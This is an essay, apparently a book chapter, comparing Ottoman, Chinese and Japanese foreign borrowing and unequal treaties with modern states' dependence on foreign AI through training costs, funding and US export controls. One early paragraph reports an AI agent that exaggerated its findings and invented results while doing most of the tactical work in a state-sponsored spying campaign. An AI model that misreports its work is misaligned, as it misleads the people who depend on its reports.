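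Adults can have the same problem. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, asked 52 programmers to complete a task with a software library new to them. Those with an AI assistant were not significantly faster, and they scored 50 percent on a test of what they had learned, compared with 67 percent for those without one. Those who asked the assistant for explanations did better than those who let it write the code.

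These experiments were short, and none followed a government agency over several years. Still, they suggest that AI makes learning easier for people who are trying to learn, but also makes it easier for everyone else to avoid it. Similarly, Mauser's rifles were good enough that the Ottoman army's arsenal never had to make them.

For now, agencies need people who can check a model's work. Woodward and Rogoyski describe a 2025 spying campaign in which a state-sponsored group had an AI agent do 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work. The agent exaggerated its findings and invented some results, so the attackers had to check them by hand. A defender whose staff had stopped learning could not make such checks. One precaution would be for staff to run some network tests without AI and compare their findings with the model's.

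## Paying for reform without losing control of revenue

Foreign teachers cost little compared with the ships, guns and railways they taught people to use. Few governments could buy all of these from one year's taxes, but after 1850 they could borrow in London and Paris, where investors would lend to almost any state that offered a high enough return. The Ottoman Empire borrowed heavily and lost control of several taxes. China borrowed little until it had to pay indemnities to the states that had defeated it, and its customs revenue then went to foreign creditors. Japan took two small loans, took no more for over twenty years, and then borrowed on a large scale without handing any tax to foreign officials.

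### The Ottoman loans

The Ottoman government took its first foreign loan in 1854 to fight Russia in the Crimean War. The loan had a face value of £3 million and carried 6 percent interest, and investors paid £80 for every £100 of face value. In 1855 Britain and France guaranteed the interest on a second loan, and investors accepted 4 percent and paid slightly more than face value. Later loans had no such guarantee.

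The issue price mattered because a borrower pays interest on the face value. Suppose a government sells a 6 percent bond at 60. It receives 60 and pays 6 a year, which is 10 percent of the cash it got. It must also repay 100, which raises the full cost to about 10.4 percent a year if repayment is due after thirty years, or about 13.5 percent if it is due after ten.

These terms are close to real ones. In 1873 the Ottomans sold 6 percent bonds at 58½ percent of face value, which gave investors a return of 10.3 percent. Japan paid investors 7.6 percent that year and the United States 4.9 percent.

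Between 1854 and 1874 the Ottoman government took on debts with a face value of about 239 million lira and received about 127 million. Much of the money went to budget deficits, the armed forces and interest on earlier loans. By the mid-1870s debt payments took more than half of the state's revenue, so it could keep paying only by borrowing more. A financial panic in 1873 made investors unwilling to lend, and famine in Anatolia reduced tax receipts. In October 1875 the government announced it would pay only half the interest in cash, and in 1876 it stopped paying.

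### The Public Debt Administration

At the Congress of Berlin in 1878, European governments discussed putting Ottoman finances under their own representatives. Sultan Abdulhamid II avoided this by settling with the bondholders, and he issued the settlement as the Decree of Muharrem in 1881. According to The Globalist, the empire gave up the revenue from the salt and tobacco monopolies, the stamp and spirits taxes, the fish tax and the silk tithe in certain districts until it had paid off the debt. In return, the bondholders cut the debt roughly in half and accepted lower interest.

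A seven-member council in Istanbul ran the new Ottoman Public Debt Administration. Its members represented bondholders in Britain and the Netherlands (which shared a seat), France, Germany, Austria-Hungary, Italy and the empire itself, and holders of certain priority bonds. By 1912 the Administration had around 9,000 employees, more than the Ottoman finance ministry. Europeans held many senior posts, but nearly all the staff were Ottoman subjects. The Administration collected more than a quarter of the state's revenue and paid the bondholders first.

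The Régie, a company owned by European banks, held the lease on the Ottoman tobacco monopoly. Farmers could legally sell their tobacco only to the Régie or for export, and many smuggled it instead. The company's armed guards fought the smugglers for decades, and thousands of people died.

### China's customs service

Foreigners also collected one of China's main taxes, but they began by working for the Chinese government. In 1853 rebels seized the walled city of Shanghai and the customs house stopped working. The next year, local officials agreed with the foreign consuls to have foreign inspectors assess the duties, and the system later spread to the other treaty ports. Robert Hart, an Ulsterman, headed the resulting Maritime Customs Service from 1863 until his death in 1911. He told his foreign staff that they were servants of the Chinese government.

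The service was honest by the standards of the time, and its annual revenue rose from about 8 million taels in the mid-1860s to over 20 million by the late 1880s. Beijing knew how much the service collected, but not how much provincial officials collected from most taxes. The money helped pay for the Jiangnan Arsenal, the Fuzhou shipyard and lighthouses along the coast. However, treaties limited most duties to about 5 percent.

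China's defeat by Japan in 1895 changed who benefited from its customs revenue. China owed Japan 200 million taels, plus 30 million for the return of the Liaodong peninsula. To pay, it borrowed nearly £48 million in Europe in three loans between 1895 and 1898 and pledged its customs revenue to the lenders. The contract for the 1896 loan also obliged China to leave the customs administration unchanged until it had repaid the loan.

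The settlement after the Boxer Rebellion added 450 million taels to what China owed in 1901, to be paid over 39 years at 4 percent interest. Interest in the first year was 18 million taels, and the scheduled payments totaled about 982 million. Customs revenue could not cover the payments, so the foreign powers also took a claim on the salt tax, and the provinces had to contribute.

Until 1911 Hart's officials assessed the duties, but Chinese officials held the money. During the revolution that year Hart's successor, Francis Aglen, took charge of the money and deposited it in foreign banks so that the creditors would be paid. The new republic received only what was left, and needed the agreement of foreign diplomats to get it. In 1913 it borrowed another £25 million but received only about £21 million of it, and had to accept foreign inspectors in the salt administration too.

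### Japan's early loans and the years without them

Hart's predecessor in the Chinese customs, Horatio Nelson Lay, arranged Japan's first foreign loan. In 1869 he offered the new Meiji government £1 million at 12 percent to build a railway. Ministers thought he would borrow the money privately from wealthy friends. Instead he raised it through a public bond issue in London at 9 percent, with Japan's customs duties as security, and planned to keep the difference in interest. When the government found out, it cancelled his contract and had to pay £70,000, or 7 percent of the loan, to settle the dispute.

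In 1873 the Japanese government sent an official, Yoshida Kiyonari, to raise its second loan, and he compared offers from bankers in the United States and Europe. He raised £2.4 million at 7 percent to help buy out the samurai's stipends, and pledged rice instead of customs duties. Investors applied for four times the amount on offer. Japan repaid the loan on schedule in 1897.

Japan issued no other foreign loan until that year. In 1880 two senior ministers proposed selling bonds abroad to fund a new bank, but Matsukata Masayoshi, then home minister, objected. *Why did Countries Adopt the Gold Standard?* (Mitchener, Shizume and Weidenmier, 2008) quotes his warning that Japan could become "a country like Egypt, Turkey or India". He thought a large foreign debt would be especially dangerous because the unequal treaties still bound Japan.

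Matsukata became finance minister in 1881, cut spending and withdrew much of the paper money that the government and banks had issued. The price of rice fell by about half. Farmers owed the land tax in fixed amounts of money, so they had to sell about twice as much rice to pay it, and many lost their land. According to Mitchener and colleagues, the government also issued seventeen domestic loans between 1870 and 1896, and by the end of 1896 private investors outside the banks held 160 million yen of its bonds. Japan could do without foreign lenders because its tax system reached most villages and enough people had savings to lend.

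The Chinese indemnity was about 360 million yen, over four times the Japanese state's annual revenue before the war and far more than the government could have saved. Matsukata asked China to pay in pounds in London instead of silver, so China borrowed in Europe to pay Japan there. Japan spent much of the money on its army and navy, and used some as the reserve for a gold standard, which fixed the yen's value in gold from October 1897.

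### The war with Russia

In 1904 Japan expected a war with Russia to cost 450 million yen, about a third of which it would have to spend abroad. The Bank of Japan's reserve of gold and silver fell from 117 million yen at the end of 1903 to 67 million the following May. The government sent the bank's vice-governor, Takahashi Korekiyo, to London to borrow.

Best, in *Financial Diplomacy*, describes the first offer Takahashi received there, on 10 April. Three financial houses would lend £3 million at 6 percent for five years if Japan pledged its customs duties and let them appoint someone to supervise its customs, as Hart did in China. Takahashi replied that Japan had never defaulted on a foreign loan and that treating it like China was insulting. The bankers dropped their demand for a supervisor but kept the customs duties as security.

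As Japan won its first battles, Takahashi raised the London offer to £5 million at once, half of what his government wanted. At a celebratory dinner, he sat beside Jacob Schiff, a New York banker who opposed the Russian government because of its treatment of Jews. Schiff offered to sell the other half of the loan in the United States. Japan's success in borrowing depended partly on luck and on a lender who had his own reasons to want Russia to lose.

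| Japanese foreign loan | Face value | Interest | Price to investors | Return to investors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1870 | £1 million | 9% | 98 | 9.2% |
| 1873 | £2.4 million | 7% | 92½ | 7.6% |
| 1899 | £10 million | 4% | 90 | 4.4% |
| 1904, May | £10 million | 6% | 93½ | 6.4% |
| 1904, autumn | £12 million | 6% | 90½ | 6.6% |
| 1905, two war loans | £60 million | 4½% | 90 | 5.0% |
| 1907 | £23 million | 5% | 99½ | 5.0% |

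The return is the yearly interest divided by the price. Japan paid more than this because the banks took a commission and the 1904 bonds ran for only seven years. Smethurst's *Takahashi Korekiyo, the Rothschilds and the Russo-Japanese War, 1904–1907* reports that Japan received 90 for every 100 it borrowed in May 1904 and 86½ in the autumn. Over seven years, those terms cost Japan about 7.9 and 8.7 percent a year. The four war loans raised a nominal £82 million, almost half of what the war cost.

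Japan won the Russo-Japanese War but received no indemnity, and its war debt limited its choices afterwards. Smethurst describes how Takahashi fought for years to hold down spending so that Japan would not default, and opposed two new army divisions in 1912. Unlike the Ottoman government, Japan's government could decide for itself what to cut.

### What moved Japan's borrowing costs

Sussman and Yafeh (2000), in *Institutions, Reforms, and Country Risk*, studied Japanese government bonds in London from 1870 to 1914 to find which events reduced the risk premium, the extra return investors demanded for lending to Japan. Investors did not respond immediately to most new institutions. The gold standard reduced the premium significantly, and the victory over Russia let Japan borrow more. In a 1998 working paper of the same title, Sussman and Yafeh add the 1902 alliance with Britain, and allow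 that institutions such as a central bank or a constitution may help a country's credit in the long run.

Mitchener and colleagues dispute Sussman and Yafeh's finding that the gold standard lowered the return on Japan's debt by about two percentage points in 1897. To get a continuous series, Sussman and Yafeh appear to have joined the old 7 percent loan to a 5 percent loan that reached the market that year. Investors knew that Japan would repay the old loan at face value by April 1897, so they had no reason to pay much more than face value for it. Its return therefore stayed close to 7 percent, even if Japan could have borrowed at a lower rate. When the series switched to a 5 percent bond selling at about face value, the return dropped to 5 percent for reasons unrelated to gold.

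Mitchener and colleagues looked instead at a single 5 percent bond that traded in London before and after Japan adopted the gold standard. Its price averaged 105.5 in March 1897, when the gold standard became law, and had fallen to 97 by December, so its yield rose from 4.7 to 5.2 percent. Statistical tests on bonds in Tokyo also showed no significant drop in yields. When Japan offered £10 million of bonds in London in 1899, the public bought less than a tenth, and the Japanese government and central bank had to take almost 45 percent. Mitchener and colleagues did find that the gold standard increased Japan's trade.

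Their criticism is convincing because a bond about to be repaid is poor evidence of what a new loan would cost, but it doesn't affect Sussman and Yafeh's other findings. Best's account supports the importance of military success. Between 12 and 20 April 1904, as good news arrived from the war, Japan's existing bonds rose by 3¼ to 5 points while Russia's fell by 2½. By 1907 Japan could borrow at 5 percent without pledging any revenue. Military success lowered the cost of borrowing, but a weak state usually needs to borrow before it has had any such success.

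### What foreign control cost and what it brought

While negotiating the 1907 loan, Takahashi asked why Japan should pay 5 percent when China and Siam paid less. Part of the answer may be that lenders to China trusted its foreign-run customs service. Lower interest rates are the best argument for foreign financial control. The Ottomans had paid about 10 percent before 1875 but could borrow at around 5 percent or less in the decades after 1881.

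Foreign control also improved some administration. The Ottoman Public Debt Administration taught silk growers to check for disease using Louis Pasteur's methods, and silk production recovered. Hart's service published reliable trade statistics and set up a national post office. Local staff in both organizations learned modern accounting.

Foreign management was only one reason Ottoman loans became cheaper. The bondholders had also cut the debt in half, which would make any borrower safer, and interest rates were falling across Europe. Some of what the Administration ran already existed. The Ottoman government had created a central salt monopoly in the 1860s, years before it handed the salt revenue to its creditors.

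Once creditors have first claim on the money, the stronger argument is that foreign control is a loss of sovereignty. Even in a war or a famine, an Ottoman minister could not spend the pledged salt revenue on soldiers or grain until the bondholders had been paid. The government also could not take the revenue back by dismissing the officials who collected it. In China, employing foreigners did not cause the loss. Before 1895 Hart's service collected money that Beijing could spend, but after 1901 many of the same officials were collecting it mainly for creditors.

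Japan's refusal to let foreign officials decide how it spent its customs revenue also had a price, but a modest one. If it paid half a percentage point more than China on its £23 million loan of 1907, the extra interest came to £115,000 a year, about an eighth of the price of the battleship *Mikasa*.

### What a frontier model costs

The price of staying at the front rises much faster for AI than it did for battleships. Woodward and Rogoyski put the growth in cost at a factor of two to three and a half a year. In 2024 researchers at Epoch AI estimated 2.4 times a year for the most expensive training runs since 2016. If a leading run costs 1 billion dollars now, then after three years it would cost

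- at 2.4 times a year: 2.4 × 2.4 × 2.4 = 13.8 billion dollars
- at 3.5 times a year: 3.5 × 3.5 × 3.5 = 42.9 billion dollars

A government that kept its budget at 1 billion dollars could then afford between a fourteenth and a forty-third of a leading run.

Companies rarely publish their training costs. Epoch AI estimated that the chips and energy used to train OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, cost about 40 million dollars, and that those for xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, cost about 490 million. The two estimates are not strictly comparable, but they imply that costs rose by a factor of about 2.9 a year. At that rate, training a leading model would cost roughly 2 billion dollars by the end of 2026.

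The final training run is also only part of the expense. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about 5 billion dollars on computing for research in 2024, most of it on experiments rather than the final runs of released models. Data centres cost even more. OpenAI and its partners planned to spend 500 billion dollars on 10 gigawatts of capacity (about the output of ten large nuclear reactors) in their Stargate project, or 50 billion per gigawatt.

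American companies can raise such sums from investors. Woodward and Rogoyski report that private investment in AI in the United States reached $285.9 billion in 2025, and that Anthropic raised $65 billion in a single round in May 2026. Few governments could match that every year, but a state that can accept the abilities of older models doesn't have to, because better methods keep reducing the computation needed to reach any given level of ability.

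### Who pays and who owns the result

The Gulf states, the European Union and Japan pay for their AI programmes in different ways, and each ends up owning something different.

| | Main source of money | What the programme's backers own | What they still need from abroad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gulf states | Oil wealth, through state funds and companies | Data centres and shares in AI companies | Chips and most frontier models |
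| European Union | EU and national budgets, with private investors for the largest sites | Public supercomputers; private or mixed ownership of the largest sites | Chips and frontier models |
| Japan | Subsidies from the national budget and bonds, alongside company money | The companies own the machines and models they build | Chips and most frontier models |

In Abu Dhabi, the Emirati company G42 is building the first gigawatt of a planned five-gigawatt campus, and OpenAI and Oracle are to operate it. Emirati investors can own the site but still need American licences for its chips. The state-backed fund MGX has also bought shares in OpenAI and xAI. They may earn a large profit, but a small shareholder can't make either company keep serving a country if the American government forbids it. Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund owns Humain, which builds data centres and develops Arabic-language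 models.

The European Union shares costs with its members. It paid half of the 500 million euros for JUPITER, a supercomputer in Jülich, Germany, and the German federal and state governments paid the rest. A public European body owns the machine. In 2025 the European Commission proposed a 20-billion-euro fund for up to five "gigafactories", which are much larger AI data centres. Private investors would supply most of the money for these. At Stargate's prices, 20 billion euros would buy a little under half a gigawatt of capacity.

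Japan subsidises companies instead. Its economy ministry agreed to pay up to half the cost of new AI machines owned by Sakura Internet, a Japanese cloud company. In late 2024 the government promised at least 10 trillion yen, then about 65 billion dollars, for AI and chips by 2030. It can raise some of this by selling yen bonds, largely to Japanese investors, so a dispute with a foreign lender is unlikely to stop the programme.

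None of these arrangements gives a foreign creditor control of a tax, but a government can still take out a loan that outlasts what it buys. AI chips lose much of their value in about five years. If a state buys them with a thirty-year bond, its taxpayers will still be paying for them long after it has replaced them. The Turkish republic paid the last of its share of the Ottoman debt in 1954, long after the ironclads of the 1860s and 1870s were gone.

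### A 500-billion-dollar allied model

Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment who writes about AI policy, estimated in 2026 that a group of allies could build a competitive frontier model for about 500 billion dollars over four years. His ideal group is the European Union, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, South Korea and Japan. He expects the price to rise by about 100 billion dollars for every six months the allies wait.

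Leicht calls the figure an educated guess, but a rough check makes it plausible. He thinks the project would need about 3 million of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips. If each uses 2 kilowatts, including networking and cooling, together they would draw 6 gigawatts, and that capacity would cost 300 billion dollars at Stargate's price per gigawatt. Staff, power, research and cost overruns could account for much of the rest.

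Spending 500 billion dollars over four years would take about a third of one percent of the group's combined output each year. Japan's war loans of 1904 and 1905 came to roughly a quarter of one year's output. So these countries could afford the project, but Leicht thinks it probably won't happen. The builders would have no clear way to earn the money back, so he compares the model to a warplane, which a state buys for security rather than profit. Treasuries would have to agree to fund it on those terms, and keep paying if the United States threatened tariffs or withheld chips. Japan's leaders agreed to borrow in 1904 because the country was already at war. Four years of funding also wouldn't keep the model at the frontier if costs kept growing afterward.

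### Where the comparison with debt fails

If a ministry stops paying for a foreign model, it loses the service, but the supplier doesn't start collecting the state's taxes or put officials in its customs house. Most AI contracts also create no debt that grows with unpaid interest. Rich states that depend on foreign AI can borrow in their own currencies, which Japan in 1904 and the Ottomans could not do abroad on any useful scale. So a state can be highly dependent on foreign AI and still have sound public finances.

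Foreign AI could still affect revenue in other ways. Leicht expects tax receipts to fall if AI moves income from workers, whom governments tax heavily, to companies, which they tax lightly. He would rely on corporate income tax, because data centres are hard to move to a tax haven. But much of the profit may go to foreign companies, whose government may object to new taxes on them. In June 2025 Canada dropped its digital services tax, which fell mainly on American technology companies, after President Trump broke off trade talks over it. Canada kept the legal power to levy the tax, so it lost much less than the states that gave up tariff autonomy in the nineteenth century, but foreign pressure kept it from using that power.

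In AI, the suppliers carry the heaviest debts. Woodward and Rogoyski warn that the leading companies' borrowing far exceeds their earnings, which leaves them dependent on investors' confidence. If that confidence fell, some could close or, more probably, pass to new owners with different prices and plans. A government can't prevent this by balancing its own budget, but it can avoid paying years in advance. If a supplier went bankrupt, a ministry that had prepaid would have to seek its money back alongside the other creditors.

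## Negotiating with the powers that supply the technology

The countries that lent to China, Japan and the Ottoman Empire also held treaty rights over the borrowers' tariffs and courts, and Britain, France and Germany built many of the three states' ships and guns. A minister who wanted to end those rights had to bargain with governments he could not risk offending.

### What the treaties took away

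China's 1842 treaty with Britain opened five ports. A supplementary agreement in 1843 set most duties at around 5 percent and put British subjects accused of crimes under British law.

In 1858 Townsend Harris, the American consul, negotiated the treaty that became the model for Japan's others, using reports of British attacks in China to press the shogunate. It set duties of 20 percent on most imports, 35 percent on alcohol and 5 percent on a short list of goods. Weeks later Britain signed a similar treaty that added cotton and woollen manufactures, the goods that mattered most to its exporters, to the 5 percent list. *The Revision of Japan's Early Commercial Treaties* (Cortazzi, Hoare and colleagues, 1999) recounts how the foreign envoys, led by the British minister Harry Parkes, had import duties cut to a uniform 5 percent in 1866.

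European merchants had paid a 3 percent duty under the Ottoman capitulations. The 1838 convention with Britain raised the total duty on imports to 5 percent, set the export duty at 12 percent and abolished state monopolies. An Ottoman producer selling abroad therefore faced more than twice the duty rate that a British manufacturer paid to sell in Istanbul.

| | First treaty duty on imports | Later changes | Tariff autonomy |
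|---|---|---|---|
| China | About 5 percent from 1843 | Mostly fixed sums in silver, which lost value against prices | 1929 |
| Japan | 5 to 35 percent from 1858 | 5 percent from 1866; 5 to 15 percent on listed British goods from 1899 | 1911 |
| Ottoman Empire | 5 percent from 1838 | 8 percent from 1861; 11 percent from 1907 | 1929, as the Turkish Republic |

Most-favoured-nation clauses made these concessions hard to undo. Such a clause entitles a country to any advantage that its treaty partner gives to another country, and in Japan's early treaties with the Western powers, only those powers had this right. Atsumi and Bernhofen (2011), in *The effects of the unequal treaties on normative, economic and institutional changes*, report that Harris offered Japan the same right in the United States. The Japanese negotiators declined because they did not realise its value. In 1869 Austria-Hungary,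 which hardly traded with Japan, signed a treaty that Parkes had drafted. It widened foreigners' exemption from Japanese jurisdiction, and the other powers could claim the wider exemption through their own clauses.

Under extraterritoriality, a Japanese merchant with a claim against a Briton had to sue in a British consular court, and any appeal went to a British court in Shanghai. The foreigners had some good reasons for wanting this in 1858, since Japanese officials commonly tortured suspects and the country had no published criminal or civil code.

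### What low tariffs did

Fixed low duties clearly reduced government revenue. When Japan's general rate fell from 20 to 5 percent, the government lost three-quarters of the duty on the same goods. China's tariff of 1858 set most duties as a fixed amount of silver per unit, and the powers did not agree to a general revision until 1902. If the price of a bale of cloth doubled from 100 to 200 taels, a duty of 5 taels fell from 5 percent of its value to 2.5 percent.

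The effect on industry is harder to establish. Cortazzi and colleagues mention the common view that low duties delayed Japan's industrialisation by leaving new factories without protection. Before 1914 Latin America had the world's highest tariffs and grew quickly, while Asia had the lowest and grew slowly. But the two regions also differed in land, migration and government, so the contrast is weak evidence about the effect of tariffs alone.

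Japan's record suggests that the damage was limited. Its manufactured exports began to grow while import duties were still 5 percent, and by 1897 it exported more cotton yarn than it imported. The falling silver yen gave its mills some protection that no treaty could forbid. The treaties also kept most foreign merchants in a few ports, which left trade inside the country to the Japanese.

Opening to trade also brought gains. Bernhofen used the end of Japan's isolation as a natural experiment, and the resulting estimate was a gain of no more than 8 or 9 percent of national income. That is worthwhile, but it does not show that Japan would have gained less with a tariff of its own choosing. Silk is an example of protection working. Atsumi and Bernhofen report that nearly all the raw silk used by Kyoto's weavers was imported until 1683, but only 9 percent was in 1715–24 and 2 percent in 1747.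 Japanese growers took more than a generation to learn the trade while the country was largely closed, and raw silk became a major export once it opened.

The 1838 convention raised the Ottoman import duty, but it took away the government's power to raise duties or create a monopoly in an emergency. The government soon needed that power during the Crimean War, and it borrowed abroad. Aksan describes the longer-term result as "informal colonization by France and Britain", which fits the combination of debt, foreign courts and fixed duties better than the tariff alone.

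### Japan's forty years of treaty revision

The treaties allowed Japan to ask for changes from July 1872. The Iwakura Mission failed to secure any, and the powers stayed united for some years. In 1873 Italy was ready to give up part of its legal protection so that its merchants could buy silk inland, but the other powers forced it to abandon the plan. When Japan offered the Americans similar terms in 1878, the other powers announced that they would claim any new trading rights under their most-favoured-nation clauses without accepting Japanese jurisdiction in return.

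Japan removed the best argument for foreign courts by writing new legal codes. It issued a penal code modeled on French law in 1880. The *Japan Gazette*, a British newspaper in Yokohama, complained the next year that the codes did not provide for juries. British merchants also worried that concessions in Japan would encourage China to ask for the same.

Inoue Kaoru, foreign minister for most of the 1880s, tried to reassure the powers. *For Japan's Survival*, a study of the writer Shiga Shigetaka, describes how Inoue offered to seat foreign judges on Japanese courts and to let foreigners live, own property and trade anywhere in the country. Many Japanese thought these terms would be worse than the existing treaties. In 1886 the British steamer *Normanton* sank off the coast. Its captain and European crew reached the boats, while all the Japanese passengers drowned. A consular inquiry cleared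 the captain, and a British court later gave him only three months in prison. Public anger over the case made any compromise on foreign judges harder to defend, and Inoue resigned in 1887.

His successor, Okuma Shigenobu, proposed foreign judges only in the highest court. *The Times* of London printed his terms in April 1889, and a Japanese newspaper republished them weeks later. In October a nationalist threw a bomb at Okuma, who lost a leg. Oishi's *青木外相期の条約改正交渉* records that in December the cabinet set down two conflicting opinions, one of them in favor of refusing to ratify treaties Japan had already signed.

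The failures improved Japan's position. After 1889 it was clear that no Japanese minister would survive offering to appoint foreign judges, so Japan's refusal to offer them was believable. Japan now had a constitution, and a parliament from 1890, and some politicians wanted to repudiate the treaties outright. Japan demanded more in each round of talks. A missionary later told Ernest Satow, the British minister in Tokyo, that the powers should have accepted Japan's proposals of 1882, and Satow agreed.

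Britain signed a new treaty in London on 16 July 1894. The text in "The World and Japan" Database's *Anglo-Japanese Treaty of Commerce and Navigation* shows how the two sides divided what each wanted:

- British courts in Japan would close, and Japanese courts would take over their cases.
- The treaty would take effect at least five years after signature, and only after Japan had given a year's notice.
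- British subjects could live and trade throughout Japan, but could lease land rather than own it.
- Japan would first join the international agreements on patents and copyright.
- Duties on listed British goods would be 5 to 15 percent, with cotton yarn at 8 and cotton cloth at 10.
- Most-favoured-nation treatment would now apply in both directions.

Japan also promised not to give notice until its new codes were in force. The civil code took full effect in July 1898, and the treaty took effect a year later.

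Japan signed this treaty nine days before the first shots of its war with China, so it was not a prize for victory, as historians sometimes present it. The approach of war may have weakened Japan's bargaining position, since critics accused the foreign minister, Mutsu Munemitsu, of conceding too much because of it. Victory probably helped Japan negotiate with the remaining powers, but some of them also wanted orders for ships in return for signing. In March 1896 Satow noted a report that Germany would not sign until it had an order for an ironclad and a cruiser. Satow had told a British shipbuilder's agent that he could not "tout" for the firm but would drop a hint. Germany signed that April, and a German yard received an order for a cruiser in 1897.

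Tariff autonomy took another twelve years. In July 1910 Japan gave notice that it would end the 1894 treaty. The foreign minister, Komura Jutaro, expected duties on some British goods to rise to three or even five times their old level, and manufacturers in Lancashire and Yorkshire protested. Britain charged no duty on most Japanese goods, so it had few cuts to offer in exchange. Under Komura's solution, Britain would keep certain Japanese goods, such as silk cloth, free of duty, and Japan would lower its new rates on British cotton, wool and iron. Either side could withdraw from the tariff terms after a year, with six to twelve months' notice.

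Japan therefore gained full legal control of its tariff in July 1911 and immediately agreed to use it with restraint, making concessions that it could now withdraw. Cortazzi and colleagues link this restraint to Japan's need for loans from London and its wish to renew its alliance with Britain. One Tokyo newspaper called the concessions a victim of the alliance.

Other European states had a more ordinary reason to sign. *A European Political-Economic Space that Embraced Japan* (Kawashima, 2018) explains that many of them had two rates of duty on the same product, a general rate set by law and a lower one for countries with which they had exchanged concessions. Once Japan had its own general tariff, it could offer reductions from that tariff and join this network of treaties. The network was hard to break up because the more treaties a country had, the more partners it would upset by leaving.

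### Why China and the Ottoman Empire waited longer

Legal reform alone did not free a state from foreign courts. The Ottomans adopted a French-style commercial code in 1850 and a penal code in 1858, decades before Japan finished its own. At the Paris peace conference of 1856, they asked the powers to reconsider the capitulations. The powers agreed that the subject should be discussed but kept their privileges.

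Japan could bargain with access to its interior, which it kept largely closed to foreign merchants until they accepted its courts. The Ottoman Empire had less to offer because foreigners already traded throughout it. In 1867 its government also let them own land, and in return secured only an agreement that Ottoman law would govern disputes over that land. The powers also had more to protect there, including the bondholders' claims and, in many cases, local Christians whose protection gave them a reason to intervene.

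In a treaty of 1902, Britain promised to give up extraterritoriality in China once it was satisfied with the country's laws and courts. It also agreed to let import duties rise to 12.5 percent if China abolished the *lijin*, a transit tax, but Beijing could not make the provinces give it up. The dynasty had barely begun to introduce new legal codes when it fell. Britain and the United States gave up their courts in China only in 1943, when they needed China as an ally against Japan.

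The Ottoman government unilaterally announced the end of the capitulations in September 1914, while the powers were at war with each other. Their ambassadors protested, even those of Austria-Hungary and the empire's new ally, Germany. The powers accepted the change in 1923, after a Turkish army had won a war of independence.

By then Japan had itself long benefited from unequal treaties. It imposed one on Korea in 1876, and after defeating China it gained extraterritorial rights there too.

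### Playing one power against another

Weak states can gain from their suppliers' rivalries, and the Ottomans did so for most of a century. In 1833 Mahmud II let Russian troops land near Istanbul to stop the army of Muhammad Ali, his rebellious governor in Egypt. In return, Russia got a treaty that closed the Dardanelles to other countries' warships. The sultan then turned to Britain, and the 1838 convention was part of what he gave for its support. The convention's ban on monopolies also threatened Muhammad Ali's revenue. Britain helped drive his army out of Syria in 1840, and in the Crimean War Britain and France fought Russia on the Ottoman side.

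Each power that protected the Ottoman Empire wanted something in return. In 1878 Britain promised to help defend the sultan's Asian provinces and in exchange took over the administration of Cyprus. After France occupied Tunisia in 1881 and Britain occupied Egypt in 1882, Abdulhamid II relied more on Germany, which sent officers and rifles and later won the concession for a railway towards Baghdad. Between 1911 and July 1914 his successors sought alliances with Britain, Russia and France. All three refused, and on 2 August 1914 the Ottomans signed an alliance with Germany.

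These rivalries helped the empire survive, because no power wanted another to control Istanbul and the Straits. But they did little to end the capitulations, since all the powers enjoyed the same privileges and none gained by giving them up first.

Qing officials had an old phrase for the same policy, "using barbarians to control barbarians". It seemed to work in 1895, when Russia, Germany and France made Japan return the Liaodong peninsula. The next year Li Hongzhang signed a secret alliance with Russia against Japan and let Russia build a railway across Manchuria. But when Germany seized Jiaozhou Bay in 1897, Russia took Port Arthur, at the tip of the peninsula Japan had returned, instead of defending China. Britain and France then demanded leases of their own, so the powers kept the balance among themselves by each taking a share of China.

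Japan had more to offer a partner. According to a dissertation by Suzuki, Britain and Japan found it hard to build closer ties between 1876 and 1894 because each had to put its relations with the Qing first. China's defeat removed that obstacle. In 1901 the British Admiralty calculated that Britain would soon have four battleships in East Asian waters against nine French and Russian ones, and Japan's new fleet could reverse that imbalance. Japan also had an alternative to Britain, as the former prime minister Ito Hirobumi was in St Petersburg that winter exploring an agreement with Russia.

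Britain and Japan signed their alliance on 30 January 1902. Each promised to stay neutral if the other fought one enemy in East Asia, and to enter the war if a second power joined that enemy. When Japan attacked Russia in 1904, Russia's ally France risked war with the Royal Navy if it joined, and it stayed out. Britain stayed neutral, and Japan had only Russia to fight.

Britain and Japan strengthened their alliance in 1905 and renewed it for ten years in 1911, when Britain also ensured that the alliance would not oblige it to fight the United States. Japan still depended on Britain, but Britain now depended on Japan too. The ships that made Japan a useful ally had come largely from British yards, so Japan had gained part of its bargaining power through years of buying from Britain.

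### How American law reaches an AI service

American export law began by controlling things that cross a border. The Commerce Department can require a licence to export a chip, a design or a file containing a model's weights. Someone who uses a model online receives only its answers, so American officials had not generally treated foreign use of online software as an export.

The department can, however, notify a company by "is-informed" letter that it needs a licence for a particular product and group of customers, without first publishing a general rule. Woodward and Rogoyski describe how it used such a letter against Anthropic in June 2026 to control access to running models. The legal duty fell on Anthropic, so customers who reached the models through other companies' clouds also lost access. A foreign hospital or ministry is not a party to such an order, and its contract with the supplier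 usually gives it no remedy.

The American government's power to stop a service is less intrusive than a consular court, because it does not involve trying cases in the customer's country. That country's laws still help little, since the decision concerns a company in the United States.

The diffusion framework, the January 2025 rule that also covered model weights, would have put such decisions on a published scale. It sorted countries into three tiers:

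- Eighteen close allies, including Britain, Japan, France and Germany, could import advanced chips with few limits.
- Most other countries faced a cap on imported computing power, equal to about 50,000 advanced chips each through 2027 for ordinary imports.
- Countries under an American arms embargo, including China and Russia, could get almost nothing.

Poland, a member of both NATO and the European Union, was in the middle tier. Allies in that position objected, and the Trump administration rescinded the framework that May without replacing it. Governments that had disliked their tier then had to negotiate their own terms.

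### Terms for the Emirates and other partners

The United Arab Emirates negotiated early and had a lot to offer, including money, cheap energy and land for data centres. In 2024 G42 removed equipment made by China's Huawei from its systems and received a $1.5 billion investment from Microsoft. The Emirates later accepted American export conditions and limits on technology cooperation with China in exchange for chips for its planned campus. In November 2025 the Commerce Department approved up to 35,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips for G42, subject to security and reporting requirements.

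The London think tank Chatham House considers the Emirates a valued partner rather than a vassal, because the country negotiated from strength. That is a reasonable description of the deal as signed, but the Ottoman sultans also negotiated from strength when they granted the first capitulations. The Emirates' position will weaken if other countries build enough data centres or if its American partners no longer need its money, and by then its most valuable sites will run on American hardware.

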